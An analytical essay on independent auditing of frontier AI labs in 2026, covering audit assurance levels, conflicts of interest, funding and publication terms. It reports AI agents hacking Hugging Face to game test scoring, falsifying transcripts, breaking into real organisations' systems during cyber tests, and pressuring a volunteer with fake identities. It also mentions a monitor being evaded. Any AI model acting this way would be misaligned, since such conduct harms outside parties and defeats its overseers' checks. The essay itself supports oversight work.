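| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, extensive monitoring, authority to examine anything of concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year |
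| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat, compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use, but they assume that the parts they sample are typical. At AAL-3, they can look anywhere, so they no longer need that assumption. At AAL-4, they also stop assuming that the monitoring equipment is sound. This last level is intended for arms control, such as checking an AI agreement between the United States and China.

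For the claim about deception, an AAL-1 auditor could report only that a few weeks of testing found no lies. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat the developer's deception tests and read its incident records. An AAL-3 auditor could watch for lies throughout training and internal use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, given heavy investment, and AAL-4 by late 2027. METR's work inside Anthropic is open-ended, as AAL-3 requires, but AAL-3 also requires white-box access to every model. The cost estimates are very rough and may be too low for investigations of AI agents. METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of model access alone.

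### What the Hugging Face incident shows about timing

The Hugging Face incident has become the main example in arguments for giving assessors earlier access. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether they could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that couldn't solve them began looking for ways to cheat.

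METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them joined a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

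Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this. The argument is strongest for one unusually persistent model in the experiment, which OpenAI used only internally, so a test just before release would have come too late or not at all.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in the experiment. Sol cheated frequently when METR tested its final checkpoint in June. That was a useful warning, although testing one agent at a time couldn't show what hundreds would do together on OpenAI's own network. Earlier access should therefore supplement tests of the final checkpoint rather than replace them.

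Earlier access wouldn't guarantee success either. OpenAI's own employees had far more access than any outsider, and they didn't prevent the attack. Even good records have limits, because about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale.

### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that it gives outsiders more to leak. An assessor who studies a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and a criminal who obtained the assessor's notes could use them to do the same. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, which competitors would like to know. Assessors who work for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

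Outside access to models has gone wrong before, though Charnock and colleagues think leaks by assessors are unlikely. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, according to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The contractor may not have been an assessor, but an assessor's account could be misused in the same way.

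To protect trade secrets, Apollo Research proposes that an independent assessor review the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. The developer would still have to trust the assessor with the secrets. Apollo also expects outside assessors to build expertise by working with many developers. This is an advantage, but assessors moving between companies is also what makes developers nervous.

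Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them, which would make later scores meaningless. In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue that effective outside testing needs "mutual privacy". One technical approach is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip where an assessor's test can run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

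A simpler objection is that developers need staff to set up secure access and answer questions, and that a month of testing can delay a launch or produce results for an outdated version of the model. A standard contract and a single contact person would save some of the staff time, but they wouldn't help with the delay.

### When a test harms people outside it

It became clear in the summer of 2026 that testing could itself cause harm, a risk that had received less attention. Assessors often test a model without its usual safeguards and give it realistic targets. If the test environment isn't properly sealed, the model can attack real targets.

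After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar problems. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, traces all three break-ins to a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

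- **Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of a fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **Mythos 5** published malicious software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
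- **An unreleased research model** broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact by then hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This is fair to the extent that the models had false information about where they were, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what the company wants.

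In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because METR was going to review the records.

Irregular had also tested OpenAI's models. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of them had exploited a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data. It paused the tests and added safeguards.

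AISI reported its own accident on the same day. Its testers had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. They had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

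In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases people narrowly prevented harm by being careful.

Agents misbehaved in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with one of Sol's 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts left by earlier agents, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also given some agents faulty instructions that led them to believe the task had no legitimate solution, and it hadn't told them how they could use the internet. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

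AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it, but by then it had been going on for up to three days. Neither AISI nor Anthropic had monitoring on these tests that would have stopped the models as they acted. AISI is now adding such monitoring, tighter network controls, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each test. Anthropic plans to review transcripts more continuously and to check its vendors' test environments more rigorously.

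OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its rules for outside cyber tests. The review was to cover how the company identifies risky tests, agrees their scope with assessors, and decides whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolating and monitoring the models, stopping a test, and reporting accidents quickly. These are the right subjects, since the incidents involved failures in several of them. But the announcement lists topics without setting limits, so assessors can't tell from it what they may no longer do.

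### Attacks on the assessors

Assessors are also attractive targets for ordinary hackers, because they have access to models that the public can't use. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models, after a researcher's home-made application accidentally exposed a server to the internet. METR (2026) estimates that the thief used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks.

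METR was slow to notice because its own tests often involve very heavy use. The developer had also given it free access, so there was no bill or spending limit.

The second incident could have been more serious. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some confidential model outputs had ended up in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. METR believes the attackers never saw the data.

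METR was reasonably careful for a small nonprofit. In February, METR (2026) reported that it took advice from outside security experts and had its security tested at least once a year. It also kept its most sensitive material separate, which limited the damage in March. Since the attacks, it has hired a head of security, isolated its public websites from its internal systems, and set alerts for unusual spending. Still, the incidents support the developers' worry about leaks, because even an honest assessor can lose material a developer has entrusted to it.

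### RUSI's safeguards

The most detailed proposal for managing these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

The paper identifies seven risks. Outsiders could steal a model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, or get past its safeguards. Someone could also expose information by accident, steal an assessor's login details, or keep using access that should have ended. The paper then rates how much each kind of access adds to each risk. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. Black-box access, which only lets assessors ask the model questions, is among the least dangerous, but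 it still needs protection because it is rated "high" for helping people bypass safeguards.

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. To guard against theft, a developer would log each session, let assessors examine the model only in an environment that prevents copying, and require them to delete their data afterwards. To reduce the risk from stolen logins, assessors would use physical security keys, access only what their task requires, and agree to report any breach. Their access would expire automatically when the work ended.

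These measures are sensible and mostly familiar from ordinary cybersecurity. But they make developers responsible for every technical safeguard, and METR's problems arose on METR's own systems, where a developer can't install much. One contractual safeguard, a check of the assessor's own security before access begins, would help with this. Such a check could be expensive for a small organisation to pass, and a developer could make it strict enough to keep out assessors it didn't want.

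The framework also concentrates on people who misuse access or make mistakes, and largely sets aside misbehaving models, though it mentions them. RUSI published it in May 2026, two months before the accidents at Irregular and AISI came to light. In both accidents, the model was the attacker. Safeguards that protect everyone else from the test, such as live monitoring and a properly sealed network, might have stopped them, but most of RUSI's safeguards protect the developer from the assessor.

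## Who is qualified to audit, and what makes an auditor independent?

The White House accord commits six companies to using outside auditors or evaluators, but it lets each company decide who is qualified. Desai points out that it also doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

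*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race in September to become an approved evaluator. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers. Other candidates included businesses that already test AI for clients, as the defence contractor Booz Allen does. A former Trump adviser suggested the programmer John Carmack, best known for video games. Without agreed qualifications, it is hard to judge whether he would be a worse choice than a consulting firm.

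### Two kinds of expertise

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand both AI models and auditing, and few organisations are strong in both.

Technical testers know how to bring out a model's abilities, how safeguards fail and when a score is misleading. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the government institutes have this expertise. A reviewer without it might have approved the time horizon that METR's standard scoring method gave GPT-5.6 Sol, not realising that the model's cheating had made the number unreliable.

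Assurance professionals, such as accountants and security assessors, know how to check a company's claims about itself. They agree in advance on the audit's scope and criteria, keep evidence that another auditor could recheck, and have a colleague from outside the team review the work before they issue an opinion. Schellman and the accounting firms do this routinely.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An assurance professional would ask for a list of the agents, check that it was complete, and look for monitoring records for a sample of them. A technical tester would try to get a misbehaving agent past the monitors, as METR's employee did at Anthropic. The sample might show that a tenth of the agents had no monitor, which the attack could miss. But the attack might show that the monitors were easy to fool, which the sample wouldn't.

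Desai thinks that an assessment needs both skills, and that neither qualifies someone to judge every aspect of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. Some technical testers are also borrowing methods from auditors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries and proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that the assessor tries to verify or disprove.

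Commercial experience with AI isn't necessarily enough either. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and don't measure, for example, how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities or how much its responses to prompts vary.

Even an auditor with both skills would lack a settled standard for some of the most important questions. An accountant can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but, as Cotra argues, researchers have no equivalent for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An audit opinion on that question would mostly be the auditor's own judgement.

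### What the existing certificates cover

The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems (the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI). A certified company has to assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so a company with a dangerous model could still qualify if it had assessed the danger and followed suitable procedures.

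Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists this certificate as independent validation of the company's risk frameworks. Anthropic obtained it in January 2025 from Schellman, Desai's firm. A year later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a test, and nobody noticed for about seven months. Schellman didn't necessarily make a mistake, because certifiers check a sample of procedures and don't inspect every test environment. But the certificate was clearly a poor guide to the risk of such an accident.

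ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on general rules for certifiers, which forbid them to consult on the management systems they certify. A national accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States or UKAS in Britain, can check that a certifier meets the requirements. Accreditation confirms that a firm can audit a management system, but not that it can test a frontier model.

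A newer American offering comes closer to combining the two kinds of expertise. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, developed it with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over security and related matters, with certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Desai reports that testers try out the agent itself every quarter. Repeated testing is valuable because agents change so often.

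| Standard or service | What it checks | What it leaves untested in a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | What the model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Whether a certifier can audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | The model itself, and the certifier's ability to test it |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's controls and the behaviour of an AI agent it offers | Training runs and models that only the developer's staff use |

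Governments haven't settled who is qualified to audit AI systems or what makes an auditor independent. Britain's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, and leaves formal certification of assessors for later. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "adequately qualified" evaluators but lets the companies that sign it choose them.

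Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that inspects American accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would answer the question the accord leaves open. But the body would need staff who can judge technical testers, and most people with that ability already work for the testers or the developers.

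### Money, access and personal ties

A qualified auditor may still have reasons to be lenient with a company. The auditor may want another contract, depend on the company for access, own its shares, sell it other services or hope to work there. These ties differ considerably among the main assessors.

| Assessor | Funding | Tie most open to question |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free model use, and staff with friends at AI companies |
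| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a market-rate fee from those it assesses | Interest in the next contract |
| Transluce | Largely donations | 38% of its 2025 revenue came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays for the evaluation work | It is a major customer of Anthropic |
| Goodfire | Investors, who have included Anthropic | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

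Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly until better ways of funding them exist. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still has an incentive to please a client who may hire it again.

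Unpaid assessors have financial ties too. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 OpenAI employees gave 6% of its revenue and Anthropic employees gave 32%, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and a sceptic could suspect it of being too harsh as easily as too lenient, because employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave it more than OpenAI's own did. The figures leave out donations from people who had already left a developer but may still own shares in it. Even so, few assessors disclose this much.

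Accenture has more direct ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The two companies also have a joint business group that helps Accenture's clients adopt Claude. These ties make Accenture's review look more like a second-party audit than a third-party one. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it acknowledged part of the problem, saying that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly but that neither existed yet.

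Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. None of this makes Goodfire's research less useful to OpenAI, but a company that helps fix a model is badly placed to tell the public whether the model is safe, because it would partly be judging its own work. OpenAI's description of Goodfire as one of its independent assessors is therefore misleading.

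### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, the same day that Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. The letter sets five minimum conditions for embedded assessments:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. They should disclose conflicts of interest and reduce them.
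- Developers should use several organisations with different views and expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak freely to the company's board.
- Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits. Evaluators also need funding that would continue after such conclusions.
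- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture fails the first condition because it does so much other business with Anthropic. Anthropic's criteria, published a month later, are easier to meet. Under them, an evaluator needs expertise, should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on that company financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could plausibly meet the requirement of financial independence.

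People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity, and its ban on other business would exclude large consultancies that compete with them. But the ban is reasonable. Since 2002, American law has prohibited accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The law followed the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor large consulting fees.

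In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, has serious loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

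Bak-Coleman gives two examples from published work. An evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was talking to the company about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

METR deserves some credit in the example of the job talks, because Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of METR's own report. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts. But the form should include a specific question about job offers, so that readers don't have to rely on each assessor to realise that these count.

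Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 prohibits financial control by the company being assessed but doesn't expressly prohibit control by a competitor. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire shows why this could matter, although there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for people who write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

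Brundage and colleagues propose three measures that would close some of these gaps: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments already cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

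But a strict rule, such as a four-year ban on former employees, would exclude many of the people who best understand how these models work, when there are already too few qualified assessors. Developers and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small community, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Letting former employees assess their old employer's rivals, but not the employer itself, would keep more of that expertise, although some may want those rivals to look bad.

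The small community also makes it harder to get the differing viewpoints that the Forum's second condition requires. In his earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces shared donors and staff among the Forum's twelve member organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded AIUC. Many of the organisations have received money from philanthropists connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Two assessors from this network may be less independent of each other than their separate names suggest, though shared connections don't prove that anyone's conclusions are wrong.

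### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

When Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, he named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and gives four reasons.

- **Social ties.** METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.
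- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses payment but accepts free model use that is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, had financed that programme. Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president.
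- **Authority.** METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. A bank can't opt out of its legally required supervisor, but Anthropic could ask METR to leave.

The argument about the grant is the weakest. Gyges suspects the funder expected the RAND money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. Even if that was the plan, the donors' investment in Anthropic doesn't show that they wanted a lenient review. METR also has other money, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

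Free model access is a more serious issue because METR says it uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing it would disrupt much more than one assessment. Of Anthropic's rules against payment-related and operational dependence, METR meets the first more clearly. Support from several developers makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but all of them could object to the same unwelcome finding.

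Gyges is right that 35 people can't watch everything Anthropic does. But auditors nearly always have fewer people than the organizations they audit, so they check samples and concentrate on the largest risks. METR's small staff limits how many questions it can investigate but doesn't prevent it from answering a few of them well.

Accountants distinguish independence of mind, which means judging without undue influence, from independence in appearance, which means avoiding ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt the judgement. METR's conflict policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a possible conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Many people would probably say the social ties fail this test. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board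 of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing helps, but it may not satisfy a sceptical outsider.

METR's conduct is better evidence of independence of mind. It reported that its employee had got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, which Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted publicised. It also told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which an assessor serving Anthropic's interests would have had little reason to emphasise. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is a less useful test because, although it was a safety warning, it could also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

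The lack of authority is the strongest of these objections, though Gyges calls it the least. METR can recuse staff with close ties and could hire more people, but it can't give itself a legal right to stay. Although it can tell the public about some of the problems it finds at Anthropic, it can't make the company fix them. METR itself says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it has not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", so Gyges's dispute is mainly with Amodei's comparison to banking.

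Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review would be cheap compared with $71 million, and it would give outsiders a better assessment of METR's ties than METR's own.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Good experimental evidence shows that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, though it comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

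The researchers randomly split 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, plants kept hiring their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers made four changes. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

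Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

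Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, which changed their incentives. Incompetent or unusually dishonest auditors therefore can't fully explain the false reports. However, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### What would carry over to AI?

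The accord's signatories will choose their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Auditors who want to be rehired have a similar reason to report good news, most clearly the accounting firms, consultancies and assessors such as Apollo that charge fees. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would weaken that incentive.

METR and Transluce take no payment for these assessments, but they depend on developers for access much as paid auditors depend on them for fees. A central fund would do little for their independence if developers could still decide who gets access. The body that runs the fund would need the power to assign assessors, and developers would have to accept its choice unless they had a specific objection, such as a security risk. OpenAI's right to approve each member of Transluce's team would need similar limits.

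Repeat measurements would work for some AI tests. A second assessor could rerun a sample of jailbreaks on the same checkpoint, or check whether monitoring records exist for a random set of agents. The fund could then pay a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat. It would be much harder to check a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and instruments to measure them, so technicians could show that an auditor was wrong. Two honest assessors could read the same transcripts and disagree about a model's motives, and a bonus for agreeing with the second assessor might only encourage assessors to think alike.

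Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many companies. Only six companies signed the accord, and few organisations can assess their most advanced models. If five assessors were equally qualified, each company would have a one in five chance of drawing the same assessor two years in a row. In practice there would be fewer to choose from, because a biosecurity specialist can't replace a hacking specialist. Random assignment also wouldn't help with biases that all the candidates share, which are Bak-Coleman's main concern about the nonprofits.

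The largest difference is that the law required the plants in Gujarat to submit to an audit and let the regulator punish serious polluters, so an honest report had consequences. A company that disliked its assigned auditor could leave a voluntary AI scheme. But developers wouldn't need a new law to set up a shared fund to pay auditors, and Anthropic has already said it would prefer one to paying its evaluator directly.

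## Who gets to see the results?

An assessor's findings rarely reach everyone in the same form. The developer normally reads them first, and most other readers get less. For frontier models in late 2026, the usual pattern looks like this:

| Reader | What they usually receive | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The full findings, before anyone else | The assessor's private test questions |
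| Its board | Whatever management passes on, or a full report if the contract says so | Findings that managers don't pass on |
| Governments | The results of their own tests, plus reports required by law | Many private assessments |
| Other assessors | The public version | The transcripts, prompts and code needed to repeat the work |
| Business customers | The system card, certificates and sometimes a confidential audit report | Details of how a model failed |
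| The public | The system card and whatever the assessor may publish | Redacted evidence and blocked reports |

The White House accord calls for an independent board committee that hears from both internal and external reviewers. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Unlike Transluce, that committee can delay a model's release, but the published terms don't require it to tell the public what it reads.

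Business customers can sometimes see more than the public. Accountants write SOC 2 reports partly for a company's customers, who usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read them. Someone who uses a chatbot at home sees at most a badge on a website.

### What assessors may publish

| Assessment | Can the developer block the report? | What can it remove? | Other terms that affect readers |
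|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October | Yes | Any part | METR reported that Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, 5 November | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information | METR could say whether removals mattered |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic, announced 15 October | No | Certain sensitive findings | METR will publish its risk assessments |
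| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information | Limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | No, Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No publication of results on internal-only models |

A veto is the most direct of these powers, and readers can't tell how often developers use it because blocked reports leave no public trace. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one.

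The review came out five days after Anthropic announced better terms for METR's embedded team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, had reported that the company would have no veto over the team's conclusions. But Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the earlier arrangement, which also gave them much less access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

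The effect of a redaction right depends on what the developer may remove. Under the October terms, as EconoTimes describes them, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. For the assessment published in November, it could remove anything that wasn't public. METR had begun that work in August, which probably explains the broader right. Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so a company with the broader right can remove the reasons for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place.

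Some redactions do little harm. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its staff member Lucas Sato listed what had been removed from the public version: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list is more useful than a statement that the redactions were minor, because readers can judge whether they would have wanted the missing material.

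For its Frontier Risk Report, METR needed the companies' approval to publish non-public facts, but not to publish the report itself. METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Under this arrangement, a company has to decide whether a fact is confidential before it knows how damaging the fact will look in print, but it can still withhold facts it expects to be embarrassing.

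An assessor can also check the redactions in a developer's own report. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the public version with the original. It judged the redactions on four criteria, including how much they covered and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This gave readers a second opinion on whether Anthropic had good grounds to remove text they couldn't see.

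Delays can be reasonable when a report describes a weakness the developer hasn't fixed. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often give the company 90 days before they publish, but that is a long time in AI. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they grow by about three-quarters in 90 days. A delay without a fixed end could therefore leave the public reading about a model the company has already replaced.

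The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is harder to justify. Its staff will be able to use at least one such model, but they can publish only about released ones. If they find that the internal model deceives its users and the public models don't, OpenAI's board committee will learn this but the public won't. OpenAI used the unusually persistent model in the Hugging Face incident only internally, so the rule could hide the kind of problem that embedded assessors are there to find. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it plans to document its working conditions using the Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

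### What employees may tell an assessor

Under an extra rule, Apollo Research can use what OpenAI's staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement ("attests" to it) or Apollo can establish the same finding independently.

The rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. Accountants similarly ask a company's managers to confirm important statements in writing, but they do so to supplement their own evidence. Apollo's rule, however, also gives OpenAI a way to keep an inconvenient remark out of the findings.

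How much this matters depends on whether records can support the remark. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for a gap in the records. If the engineer says that a manager pressed the team to finish a test early, there may be no record to find. Apollo would know about the pressure but could not use that information without OpenAI's confirmation.

Employees who speak to outsiders without permission also risk their jobs. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. The company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, which TechCrunch identified as METR. OpenAI said they broke company rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI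 parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

OpenAI is entitled to control who receives its secrets, and those secrets are not always safe with an assessor, as METR's own security incidents showed. But the news broke on 1 October, less than three weeks after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Whatever the three researchers did, their colleagues now have a reason to be careful about talking to an assessor unless the company has arranged the conversation.

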